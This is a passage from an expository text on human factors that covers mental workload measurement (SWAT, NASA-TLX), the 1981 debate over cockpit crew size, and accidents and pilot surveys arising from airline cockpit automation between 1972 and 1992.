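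After the accident, American regulators required plants to show the actual position of relief valves and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Power companies also rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could respond to the state of the plant, such as poor cooling of the core, without first identifying the fault. In Rasmussen's terms, the new procedures gave crews rules for situations that used to require reasoning. His framework helps explain why these changes were sensible, though regulators had enough reason to make them without it.

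Rasmussen and his colleagues later extended the work beyond power stations. In *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) drew on studies of libraries, hospitals and factories. They wanted designers to be able to predict how a new information system would change the way people work.

The framework's most direct use in design is ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in *Ecological Interface Design* in 1992. A display should support all three levels without forcing the operator to work at a higher one than her task requires. For the leaking tank, it might draw the inflow and outflow as the top and bottom edges of a shape that is a rectangle when the two are equal. If the tank leaks, the measured outflow no longer accounts for the falling level, and the operator can see the inconsistency before she works out its cause.

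Vicente and others tested such displays on a simulated process that heats water in two reservoirs. People whose display included the balances of water and energy usually diagnosed faults better than people who saw only the pumps, valves and temperatures. Rasmussen's argument had to be tested in this way, although most of the participants were students working on a small process. The test also depended on the designers having found the right balances to display, which is easier for water and heat, because they obey known physical laws, than for a hospital ward.

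## Measuring mental workload

An operator who understands her plant can still fail if she has too much to think about at once. Mental workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Around 1930 engineers were timing factory workers' movements to set piece rates, and physiologists can estimate physical effort from heart rate or oxygen use. These methods are little help in measuring the mental workload of a pilot who sits still and watches an autopilot.

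In *Toward the Definition and Measurement of the Mental Workload of Transport Pilots* (1979), Sheridan and Simpson wrote that the airline pilot had become a "flight manager" who monitors many systems but may suddenly have to take over the controls. They were most concerned about the moment when dull monitoring turns into a frantic effort to regain control or avoid a collision.

Researchers cannot simply measure performance, because an operator can keep it steady by trying harder. A pilot might hold her altitude perfectly while answering one radio call a minute, then two, then three, with more effort each time. At four calls a minute, she misses one and drifts off her altitude. Her performance at three calls did not show that she was near her limit, but a measure of how hard she was working might have.

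### Two pilots or three

A dispute about the size of airline crews made measuring mental workload urgent. Komons (1987), in *The third man*, dates the dispute from 1947. In the late 1960s the first Boeing 737s flew with a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer. According to *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the three-person crew was partly due to ALPA's policy, although the 737 had far more automation than earlier airliners.

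In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration certified another jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan gave a three-member task force 120 days to decide whether such aircraft were safe. Their findings appear in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*.

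Supporters of a third crew member argued that two pilots often had as much work as they could handle, and that automation often added to it. Their opponents replied that automation had reduced the work so much that a third person might become bored and distract the others. Both arguments depended on how heavy the pilots' workload was, and there was no agreed way to measure it.

The task force unanimously found that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. It relied heavily on the accident record. In 1980, two-pilot aircraft made about 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures, and US airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights. One year without a fatal accident is weak evidence by itself, because two-pilot aircraft averaging one fatal accident per million departures would still have had about an 18% chance of completing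 their 1.7 million departures without one. The task force also examined longer records, in which two-pilot aircraft had done at least as well as the others.

The evidence on workload was less satisfactory. Douglas, the manufacturer, had analysed how long the crew's tasks took, but this did not measure stress or mental workload. Douglas and the FAA had also flown typical airline routes with simulated faults and asked the pilots to rate their workload. ALPA criticised the rating scales and submitted a count of crew duties, which was higher on the DC-9-80 than on aircraft with three crew. McLucas and colleagues thought the count was worse than the methods it was meant to replace. Many of the duties came before take-off or after landing, when a delay hardly matters, and a count does not measure how complex the duties are or how quickly they follow one another.

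ALPA also wanted simulator tests of each new aircraft with two crew members and with three. The task force rejected this because differences in training, experience and personality would probably hide any effect of crew size. It recommended better methods for collecting pilots' own judgements instead. But it had also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews doubted that two were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not, so a method based on pilots' judgements has to separate the workload from what the pilots are used to.

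### Time required over time available

Stone, Gulick and Gabriel's *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload* applies Douglas's method to flight crews. The method compares the time a crew's tasks require with the time available. An analyst breaks each task into small actions. Extending the wing flaps, for example, involves giving a spoken command, replying to it, grasping the lever, moving it, holding it, watching the flaps extend and reporting their position. If the actions due in a given minute take 45 seconds, the workload for that minute is 75%.

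A designer can calculate workload as the time tasks require divided by the time available. The method's great advantage is that it can be used before the aircraft exists, but the result depends on the period averaged. Four minutes at 10% followed by one at 150% average only 38%, although nobody could do everything required in the last minute. The Air Line Pilots Association criticized Douglas's averages for this reason.

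A single percentage can also hide an overload of one faculty. Sheridan and Simpson suggested separate ratios for seeing, hearing, remembering and moving each hand, since a pilot's eyes may be fully occupied while her hands are nearly idle.

The method works least well for thinking, which an analyst cannot see or time. A pilot who spends 30 seconds deciding whether to divert to another airport may not move at all. Sheridan and Simpson thought that such decisions, and disagreements with controllers, caused the most troublesome workload. Pilots had told them that flying the aircraft was no trouble.

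### What a second task reveals

Another method is to give the operator an extra task and see how much capacity she has left for it. A pilot might press a button whenever she hears a tone. If she responds to 95% of the tones while cruising but only 50% while approaching an airport, the approach evidently takes more of her capacity.

Measuring workload with an extra task, such as responding to tones, works only if the pilot gives flying all the attention it needs and uses what is left for the tones. Sheridan and Simpson found that people in laboratories often thought the extra task was the one that mattered, while pilots in real flights often ignored it. The extra task also has to compete for the same capacity as the main one. Tones may interfere with radio messages, for instance, but hardly with steering, so a low score could mean that the pilot was listening to the radio rather than generally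 busy. If the extra task does interfere with flying, it is unsafe in a real aircraft.

Sandra Hart, a psychologist at NASA, tried an extra task that needs almost no equipment, in which pilots said when they thought ten seconds had passed. As their work became harder, the actual interval grew by about four seconds and varied more. Beyond a certain workload, it fell back to ten seconds and then below. A pilot who judges ten seconds correctly may therefore be relaxed or badly overloaded.

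### Hearts and brains

Physiological measures do not depend on the operator's opinion or on her score on an added task. The intervals between a resting person's heartbeats vary slightly, and demanding mental work tends to make them more even. An operator can wear a heart monitor for hours without interrupting her job, so a researcher can track these changes from minute to minute.

Speech, movement, fear and changes in breathing also affect the heartbeat, and all of them may occur at once when a pilot is in difficulty. Sheridan and Simpson noted that most physiological measures must be calibrated separately for each person, and that some of the equipment is too distracting for a pilot to wear. They had no evidence that any of these measures could identify a pilot who was about to fail better than the pilot herself could.

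Brain potentials give more specific information. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a small positive voltage, called the P300, about 300 milliseconds after a person notices an unexpected event that matters to her task. In experiments published in 1980, Wickens and others asked people to count occasional tones while doing another task. The P300 produced by the tones shrank as people had to keep track of more objects on a display, but it did not shrink in the same way when a steering task was made harder. The P300 therefore seems to reflect the demands of perceiving and thinking more than those of moving. This makes it useful for diagnosing a problem but a poor measure of total workload.

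The brain's electrical response to a tone is faint compared with the rest of its activity. Researchers usually average the responses to many tones to see it clearly, which is impractical in an emergency that lasts ten seconds.

### From handling qualities to workload

The simplest method is to ask the operator. The model for this was George Cooper and Robert Harper's 1969 scale, which test pilots used to rate how well an aircraft handles. The pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether she can control the aircraft and whether it is satisfactory without improvement. Her answers lead to a small group of descriptions, each with a rating from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable), and she picks one.

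Pilots already accepted the scale, so Sheridan and Simpson copied its form. They could not keep its wording, because workload falls as a pilot gains experience while the aircraft's handling stays the same. They looked for signs of workload that both the pilot and a trained observer could see, and chose interruptions. They sorted a pilot's tasks by how long they could wait. Some must be done at once, such as obeying a controller, some can wait about a minute, such as checking the instruments, and others can wait longer, such as working out the landing weight. The table paraphrases five of the ten ratings.

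| Rating | What happens during the flight |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The pilot finishes every task without interruption |
| 3 | Other tasks interrupt her checking and planning, but she has some idle time |
| 5 | Most of her checking and planning suffers interruptions |
| 7 | Tasks that cannot wait arrive together, and there is a small chance of error |
| 10 | She does not have enough time for all the tasks |

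This scale mainly measures time pressure. Sheridan and Simpson thought that workload had two other dimensions, the uncertainty and planning involved in a task and the psychological stress it causes, and drafted a ten-point scale for each. A pilot entering busy airspace may have plenty of time but much to decide, while a pilot landing in calm weather keeps her eyes and hands busy but has little to plan. They wrote that comparing these two phases of flight was like comparing "cows and potatoes". They had not yet tested the scales.

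### SWAT and its 27 combinations

In the early 1980s the US Air Force developed the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). It kept time and stress from Sheridan and Simpson's list but replaced uncertainty and planning with mental effort. After a task, the operator rates each of the three as low, medium or high.

There are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, possible combinations. Before the experiment, each person sorts a set of cards, one for each combination, from least to most workload. A computer then looks for numbers whose sums reproduce that person's order as closely as possible. Suppose it finds the following numbers for one pilot.

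| Level | Time load | Mental effort | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| High | 50 | 30 | 20 |

If she rates an approach as medium for time, high for effort and low for stress, her score is 20 + 30 + 0, or 50. Another pilot who cared more about stress would have different numbers, so the same ratings would give him a different score.

Hart and Staveland criticised SWAT in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 paper that introduced their competing scale. They argued that people tend to avoid extreme answers, so many different tasks are rated medium on all three factors, which would give this pilot a score of 45 every time. They also argued that the calculation requires the three factors to be statistically independent, but in all of their own experiments, ratings of time pressure and mental effort had a correlation of at least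 0.65.

The calculation requires that a person who ranks high time load above medium does so whatever the levels of effort and stress. Time pressure and effort can rise together in real tasks without breaking this rule, which weakens the second objection. The correlation does suggest, however, that the three ratings often contain much of the same information.

### NASA-TLX

Hart and Staveland defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. People differ, however, in what they count as a cost. When NASA researchers asked people in many occupations about 19 possible factors, more than 60% regarded at least 14 as equivalent to workload.

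The researchers narrowed the list by collecting ratings of nine factors and of overall workload in 16 experiments, which gave 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people. One factor was the type of activity, using Rasmussen's levels of skill, rule and knowledge. The researchers had expected knowledge-based work to be the most demanding, but they dropped this factor because ratings of it were almost unrelated to workload. They also dropped fatigue, which people seemed to regard as separate from workload. People had most often called time pressure important beforehand, yet it added little to the prediction of their overall ratings, perhaps because few of the experiments had varied it deliberately.

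The final scale has six subscales. The operator rates each by marking a line divided into 20 steps, and the experimenter converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. From each of the 15 possible pairs of subscales, the operator then chooses the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times she chooses a subscale is its weight. The experimenter calculates the overall score by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15.

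Suppose an operator has just spent ten minutes dealing with a leak from her console.

| Subscale | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Pressure from the pace of the work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
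| Effort | How hard she had to work, mentally and physically | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation, stress | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | 15 | 900 |

Her score is 900 / 15, or 60. A plain average of the six ratings would be 45, because the 10 for physical demand would count as much as the 80 for mental demand. Physical demand does not count toward the 60 because she never chose it as the larger source of her workload.

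NASA warned in its manual that some people found the performance line confusing because good performance is at the low end. If performance had a weight of 2, an operator who was pleased with her work but mistakenly marked 90 instead of 10 would add more than ten points to her overall score.

An earlier version of the scale collected the weights before the experiment, based on each person's general idea of workload. These weights reduced the variation between people by about 20% on average but did little to make the scale more sensitive to changes in the task. Hart and Staveland concluded that the source of the load depends more on the task than on the person, so they moved the weighting comparisons to after the task.

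Six men rated 13 kinds of task on the NASA Task Load Index, a revised workload scale. In one simulation of supervisory control, average workload rose from 47 in the easiest version to 73 in the hardest. In another study, people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. Ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than on paper, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

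The six ratings also accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in people's overall ratings of workload, so the subscales cover most of what people mean by "workload". This does not show that people can judge how close they are to failing, because both sets of ratings came from the same people's impressions.

Hart later wrote, in *Nasa-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, that the scale's original focus was crew size. But a regulator cannot judge from a score of 60 whether two pilots are enough, because nobody has established the score at which crews begin to fail. Hart and Staveland thought that people judge a task against similar ones they remember, and recommended giving everyone a reference task. A regulator can therefore check whether a new cockpit scores higher than an accepted one on the same flight, as manufacturers did with their time-line figures.

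### When ratings and performance disagree

In 1988 Yei-Yu Yeh and Wickens explained why a task that people perform better can also feel harder. One reason is that a more motivated person tries harder, and so usually does better but also reports a higher workload.

Yeh and Wickens argued that operators' ratings of their own workload depend strongly on the load on working memory, which grows with the number of things they have to keep in mind. Suppose one cockpit design gives a pilot a single difficult steering task, and another gives her two easy tasks, one for the eyes and hands and one for the ears and voice. She may perform better with the two easy tasks, because they compete little for the same capacity, but rate them as more work, because she has to keep both in mind. A designer who relied on ratings alone could choose the design on which pilots perform worse.

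Workload ratings can also fail to reflect a difference that is clear in performance. Hart and Staveland described an experiment in which a faster-moving target greatly affected people's tracking but explained only about 9% of the variation in an earlier version of NASA's score and 6% of the variation in SWAT's. Ratings and performance can also diverge when operators drop tasks. People in Tulga and Sheridan's experiment reported less workload after giving up on some of their tasks.

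### Too little to do

The 1981 argument about a bored third crew member raised the possibility that too little work is also dangerous. The time-line method gives a workload near zero for an operator who watches a steady display for an hour, but she may rate it much higher herself. In 1996 Joel Warm and two colleagues reviewed experiments in which people used NASA-TLX to rate their workload after long watches for rare signals. The ratings were high, especially for mental demand and frustration, which suggests that staying alert when nothing happens is hard work.

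Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested in 2002 that people's attention shrinks when they have little to do. They put drivers in a simulator with different amounts of automation and gave them a second, visual task. As the automation took over more of the driving, drivers gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at this task.

If low workload shrinks attentional capacity, an underloaded operator starts an emergency with less capacity than normal. Suppose a fault needs 50 seconds of attention in the next minute. A fully alert operator has 60 seconds available, but one whose capacity has shrunk by a quarter has only 45, so work she could normally manage overloads her. The driving experiment does not settle whether capacity shrinks, because relaxed drivers may have tried less hard at a task that did not affect their safety. In airline cockpits, automation could also remove work from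 quiet periods and add it at busy moments.

### One quantity or several

The task force noticed in 1981 that witnesses used "workload" for physical effort, for stress and for the effects of a long day. It defined workload as the combined effect of all three. A regulator needs a single answer because it must decide whether an aircraft needs a third pilot.

There is some evidence that people can rate their overall workload directly. In the original data for NASA's Task Load Index, overall ratings and weighted scores put the experimental conditions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. In 1993 Keith Hendy and two colleagues found that a single rating could be more sensitive than a score assembled from several. Many researchers now skip the 15 comparisons used to weight the index's six ratings and average the ratings instead.

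The argument for rating several dimensions is that equal total scores can have different causes. Two tasks may both score 60, one because of its pace and the other because of its difficult decisions. Slowing the first would help, but slowing the second might not. The six separate ratings are therefore more useful than the total for deciding how to reduce workload.

In 2023 Matthew Bolton and two colleagues raised a further, mathematical objection to the total, arguing that adding the subscales is meaningless. Suppose one task scores 50 for both mental demand and frustration, and another scores 80 and 20. With equal weights, both tasks average 50. But that equality means something only if the step from 50 to 80 in mental demand is as large as the step from 20 to 50 in frustration, and nobody has shown that it is. Hart and Staveland had already conceded that the intervals on their scales might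 not be equal. The objection is sound in principle, though a total that rises reliably when engineers make a task harder can still help them compare versions of the same task.

Researchers also have not agreed on a definition of mental workload. Longo (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the existing definitions and proposed another, which treats workload as how much a task activates a person's limited mental resources over time. In 2025, human-computer interaction researchers were still reviewing whether to use NASA-TLX at all. Questionnaires remain the most popular method because they are easy to use and seem to measure the right thing.

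The dispute over crew size has moved from whether two pilots can replace three to whether one can replace two. The Flight Safety Foundation reported ALPA's claim that more than a decade of NASA and FAA research shows the risks of flying with a single pilot far outweigh the benefits. ALPA cites the extra workload and the loss of a second pilot to monitor the first. The union represents pilots whose jobs are at stake, and it also opposed the two-pilot DC-9-80. But removing the second pilot, unlike removing the third, leaves nobody else in the cockpit to fly the aircraft if the only pilot collapses, a risk that no workload score can measure.

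## Airline cockpits, 1972 to 1990

A third crew member helps only if someone is watching the aircraft. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011, a wide-body jet with a crew of three, was approaching Miami in clear weather. When the crew lowered the wheels, the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on.

The captain broke off the approach. A controller sent the aircraft west over the unlit Everglades at 2,000 feet (about 600 metres), and the autopilot held that height while the crew worked on the light. The captain and the first officer pulled out the lamp assembly to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. The flight engineer climbed into a bay below the cockpit to look for the wheel.

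Then the autopilot stopped holding the altitude. Investigators thought one of the pilots had probably leaned on the control column, because a light push was enough to release the altitude hold. The aircraft began to descend gently. When it had dropped 250 feet, the voice recorder picked up a chime, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. About a minute later a radar controller saw a reading of 900 feet. He asked only how things were coming along, and the crew replied that they would like to turn back towards the airport. Half a minute later the aircraft, whose nose wheel had been down all along, hit the ground, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

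The altimeters showed the descent throughout, but the crew believed that the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, so the altimeter had low priority in Carbonell's queue of instruments. They could have discovered their mistake only by looking at the altimeter.

### Why airlines wanted more automation

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA, who had earlier worked with Ephrath on how pilots detect failures, used the Everglades crash as a case. Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* that engineers could now automate many of the crew's tasks, and that the harder question was whether they should. They suspected that cockpits might already have too much automation.

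Wiener and Curry also saw good reasons to automate. Small, cheap microprocessors had made it practical, and safety was a goal because investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. Their best example was the ground-proximity warning system, which alerts a crew that is descending too fast or flying too low over the ground. After US airlines began fitting it in 1974, under an order from Congress, accidents in which aircraft struck terrain fell dramatically in the United States and worldwide. Pilots complained about its frequent false alarms, but Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance.

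The other goal of automation was to save money. Jet fuel cost about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 and 70 cents by the end of 1979. One analysis of a major US airline found that using 3% less fuel could raise its profit by 23%, which implies that the airline spent nearly eight times its profit on fuel. A computer that flew more economical climbs and descents could save that much fuel, and Wiener and Curry expected automation to be a very good investment even after the cost of equipment and training.

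### Errors that began with the equipment

In March 1979 a Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner of Swift Aire Lines, took off from Los Angeles. The aircraft had an automatic feathering system, which senses a loss of power in an engine and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. It was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after take-off it feathered the right propeller. The crew then shut down the left engine, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

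The right engine had not lost power. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. Investigators learned that false featherings were not unusual on this type. Without the system, both engines would have kept working and the crew would have had no decision to make.

A false warning led to another accident, at Denver in November 1976. As a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at roughly 150 knots (280 kilometres an hour), the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings are about to stall, or lose lift. The airspeed and the angle of the nose were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. But they had a fraction of a second to choose between running off the end of the runway and taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. They chose to stop, and the aircraft overran the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. Wiener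 and Curry pointed out that automating this decision would have left it to a distant software designer.

Crews also had accidents after ignoring correct warnings. In July 1978 an Allegheny Airlines BAC One-Eleven approached Rochester, New York, far too fast. The ground-proximity warning sounded three times, and company procedures required the captain to abandon the landing, but he continued. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the proper speed, touched down about halfway along and ran off the end.

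Others noticed no warning. A Pan American Boeing 707 was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so smoothly that the crew did not realize it. The aircraft went into a steep descending spiral and lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Engineers say that a system that fails gradually "fails gracefully", and they usually mean it as praise. Wiener and Curry found this disconcerting in an autopilot, since the crew may notice nothing until the aircraft is far off course. Bainbridge made the same point two years later.

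The 1980 paper gives deliberately brief accounts of such events and does not report how often they happened. Because its cases were chosen to illustrate a problem, they cannot show whether automation caused more accidents than it prevented. They do show that automation can create errors that were previously impossible, so designers cannot assume that automating a task removes human error.

### Watching the pilot and watching the computer

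Wiener and Curry drew a diagram with two scales, both running from manual to automatic. One scale was for control, meaning who flies the aircraft, and the other was for monitoring, meaning who checks that all is well. The table gives an example for each corner of the diagram.

| | The pilot monitors | The computer monitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pilot controls | Flying by hand and checking the instruments | Flying by hand with ground-proximity warnings |
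| The computer controls | Watching an automatic landing with hands off the controls | Cruising on autopilot with an altitude alert |

Wiener and Curry associated high workload and fatigue with the manual end, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill with the automatic end. On their diagram, a designer can also leave the flying to the pilot and have the computer check on her, as the ground-proximity system does without ever touching the controls. Sheridan and Verplank's single scale of ten levels hides this choice, because a designer who wants more help from the computer has to move up the scale and leave less to the person.

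In the 1972 Everglades crash, the computer was both flying the aircraft and monitoring it, but it did the monitoring badly. Its only warning of the fatal descent was a single short chime, which sounded while the three crew members were absorbed in something else.

Adding more alerts would not have been a good general remedy, because cockpits were filling up with them. Wiener and Curry counted about 2.4 times as many warnings and cautions on the Boeing 747 (455) as on the earlier, smaller 707 (188), and the ratio was the same for the Douglas DC-10 (418) and DC-8 (172). Designers tended to add a device for each condition that had figured in a recent serious accident. One fault could also set off many alerts, some of them misleading, as the operators at Three Mile Island had found the year before. The industry wanted integrated systems that would sort the alerts by importance. Wiener and Curry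 supported the aim but asked whether pilots could check the logic of such a complicated system.

They also disagreed that people are simply poor monitors. A pilot is much better than any machine at noticing that her colleague is ill or behaving strangely. Monitoring is hard for her because she has many systems to watch as well as other work, and she tends to do one thing at a time. It can also require arithmetic. An aircraft that flies at 200 miles an hour and burns 100 gallons an hour needs 50 gallons to reach a destination 100 miles away. A gauge reading of 40 gallons looks normal until she works this out. Mackworth's clock test, which had a single pointer, is a poor guide to that kind of monitoring.

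### Guidelines for designers and airlines

Their guidelines follow from these cases. The crew should be able to understand what an automatic system is doing, so they can tell when it is working improperly and find out why. The system should also do the job the way its users want. Some older autopilots rocked the wings so much when following ground radio beacons that many pilots would not use that feature even on coast-to-coast flights.

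Wiener and Curry wanted automation to prevent peaks of work, because monitoring is usually the task that a busy pilot drops. Since a computer cannot easily detect when its operator is overloaded, they recommended that airlines train pilots to use the automation as a helper when they need it. They also recommended that airlines train, motivate and assess pilots as monitors, and let them experience every kind of alert and many of the possible combinations of alerts.

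They admitted that some of the guidelines conflicted with one another and that most lacked the detail of a specification, which limits their use. For example, an autopilot that displayed an explanation of everything it did would be easier to understand but would give a busy pilot more to read. The guidelines don't specify how much to display, and by 1980 manufacturers were already designing cockpits in which the autopilot did far more that needed explaining.

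### The Boeing 767 and its modes

The Boeing 767 entered service in 1982, followed within months by the narrower 757, which has an almost identical cockpit. Pilots soon called such flight decks glass cockpits because screens had replaced many of the dials. The flight management system was central to these cockpits. The crew typed the whole route into it before take-off, and it steered the aircraft along that route. The pilots could also dial a height, heading, speed or rate of climb into a panel below the windscreen and have the autopilot follow it.

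The autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, had many modes. A mode is a setting that determines how an automatic system interprets the pilot's inputs and what it will do next. A display near the centre of the pilot's instruments showed which modes were active. The system changed some modes by itself, for example when the aircraft neared its selected altitude.

Curry (1985), in *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, studied how pilots coped when three airlines began flying the 767. NASA sent an observer to the airlines' ground schools and on about 40 ordinary flights, and Curry analysed questionnaires that 102 pilots returned between February and July 1983. The pilots were experienced, but half had flown the 767 for 100 hours or less.

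More than 86% of the pilots enjoyed flying the new aircraft more than older ones, and 79% said they used its automatic devices a lot because they found them useful. But about 62% agreed, most of them only slightly, that these devices sometimes surprised them by what they did or failed to do. The table lists some of the difficulties the pilots described, in their own words.

| What pilots reported | Pilots, out of 102 |
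| --- | --- |
| Confusion over how the autothrottle and autopilot work together | 25 |
| The autopilot turned the wrong way or did not pick up the course | 20 |
| Using the wrong control, most often confusing heading and speed | 19 |
| A mode changed without anyone selecting it | 12 |
| The aircraft levelled off early in a fast climb | 7 |

The early level-off shows how two reasonable actions can produce a result that neither the pilot nor the designer wanted. An aircraft is climbing fast with 5,000 feet selected. The engines are at climb power, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. About 1,500 feet below the selected height, the system changes modes, so that the autopilot uses the nose to level off at 5,000 feet and the autothrottle controls speed. The pilot is looking outside and does not notice. A moment later a controller clears the aircraft to 10,000 feet,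 and the pilot selects the new height, expecting the climb to continue. Instead the aircraft levels off at 5,000 feet and the autothrottle reduces engine power.

Only seven pilots wrote about this, but Curry believed that almost everyone who flew the 767 had experienced it. The observer saw it on at least four flights, and it surprised both pilots each time. People answering an open question mention only what comes to mind, so the counts in the table are probably too low.

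A more serious incident began when the autopilot switched by itself from a mode that held the speed by raising or lowering the nose to one that held the rate of climb or descent. The second mode does not protect the speed, and the aircraft slowed. No warning sounded until the wings were close to stalling, and then, the pilot said, "all hell broke loose". For the first few seconds he thought of reasons why the airspeed indicator might be wrong, although it was right. Curry suggested quieter messages to alert crews earlier to falling speed, but recognized that too many would become a nuisance.

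He suspected that equipment faults had caused most of the unselected mode changes. For many of the other reports, he could not tell a malfunction from a mistake in setting up the system or a misunderstanding of how it worked. That weakens the study as evidence about pilots' understanding, but a pilot in flight cannot easily tell these causes apart either.

On at least six occasions the observer also saw a pilot respond to unwanted behaviour from the automatic equipment by changing modes or entering new values, and the situation either did not improve at once or got worse. Curry thought it would often have been smoother to switch everything off, fly by hand and then re-engage the systems one at a time. He blamed training, in which the instructor's job was to teach students to use the automatic equipment. One training captain told new captains to think of the equipment as a crew member who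 had never flown the aircraft before, and to take over whenever they would take over from that person.

Curry's most useful design idea was to show the system's goals next to its modes. The display might show "speed" for the throttle and "altitude hold" for the nose. If it also showed "250 knots" and "10,000 feet", a pilot fighting the throttle could see its target speed. In the early level-off, the display would still have shown the old 5,000 feet after she had dialled in 10,000.

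### Surprise after a thousand hours

The 767 pilots were new to the aircraft, so their confusion may have come from inexperience. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of 757 crews at two US airlines. Volunteers answered questionnaires in 1986 and again in 1987, when half of them had more than 1,100 hours on the aircraft. About 55% of pilots with over a year's experience agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that they did not understand some of its modes and features.

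The fall from 62% to 55% may only reflect the different wording of the statements in the two studies. The fact that pilots were still surprised is more informative. A pilot with 1,100 hours has had many chances to learn the system's ordinary behaviour, so the remaining surprises presumably come from behaviour she meets too rarely to learn, or behaviour that depends on a mode change she did not see.

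The answers hardly changed over the next decade. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots at another airline. Only a fifth of the pilots approached replied, giving 562 usable replies. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement about surprises averaged 3.37 and the one about poorly understood modes averaged 2.48. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft agreed less with both, which suggests that experience helps, but slowly, though pilots who dislike automation may have moved to other aircraft. Some pilots described the automation as "magic", meaning that it worked well and they did not know why.

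Surveys of this kind record what pilots remember and are willing to admit. Hutchins and colleagues added a statement about always checking the mode display, and several pilots who said they did not always do so wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

### Less work when there was little to do

In Curry's survey, 47% of pilots agreed that automation reduced their overall workload and 36% disagreed. Both groups could be right, because the effect depended on the phase of flight. The computer saved the most effort during cruise, when the crew had little to do anyway. Near an airport, where they were already busy, it was another thing to manage.

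A time-line calculation shows how this can happen. If automation cuts the crew's work from 15 seconds a minute to 5 during four hours of cruise, it saves 40 minutes. On the approach, the crew's tasks already fill 45 seconds of each minute. If a controller then changes the runway and one pilot needs 40 seconds to type the new approach into the computer, that minute contains 85 seconds of work. The flight as a whole takes much less work, but the crew cannot do everything in the minute when a mistake is most dangerous. Researchers came to call this clumsy automation.

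Twenty of Curry's pilots complained that the flight management computer responded too slowly, usually when a controller changed their instructions near an airport. Boeing's designers had foreseen the problem and intended pilots to follow the new instruction using the simpler panel, then type the change into the computer later. The NASA observer never heard anyone teach this in ground school, in the simulator or on training flights, so the designers' advice may not have reached the crews.

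Practice reduced the extra work for some pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) described interviews with 37 Boeing 767 pilots at the British airline Britannia, who had flown the type for at least a year. When they first moved from the older 737, 32 of them had often found the workload higher, especially just before and during departure. After about six months this was unusual. The survey answers on surprise were less encouraging, perhaps because practice can make a pilot quicker at the keyboard without teaching her what the autopilot will do in a situation she has not met.

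In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener concluded that the new aircraft required less physical work but more planning, choosing and monitoring. He also found that crews had less time to look outside near airports and that the two pilots needed to coordinate more closely. If one pilot changes the computer's instructions without telling the other, the other won't know what the aircraft will do.

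### Mode errors

In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Older cockpits had few opportunities for this because each control usually did one thing. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height in a typical airliner. They also found that pilots missed 30% to 40% of the changes on the mode display, even though a green box appeared around each new mode.

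The crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 is a clear example of what such an error can do. The pilots could set the descent with a single knob, which controlled the angle of the flight path in one mode and the rate of descent in the other. An entry of "−3.3" in the first mode meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "−33" in the second meant 3,300 feet a minute.

The Air Inter A320 needed to descend at about 3.3 degrees on this approach, or roughly 850 feet a minute at its speed. It descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not prove what the crew had done, but they thought the pilots had most likely set the angle while the system was in the mode for rate of descent. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate with four digits. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with the ground-proximity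 warnings that Wiener and Curry had praised in 1980.

The display's design contributed to the accident, as did the pilots' misreading of it. Two settings that differed almost fourfold in their effect looked nearly the same, so a pilot who relied on her memory of which mode she had chosen would see the number she expected.

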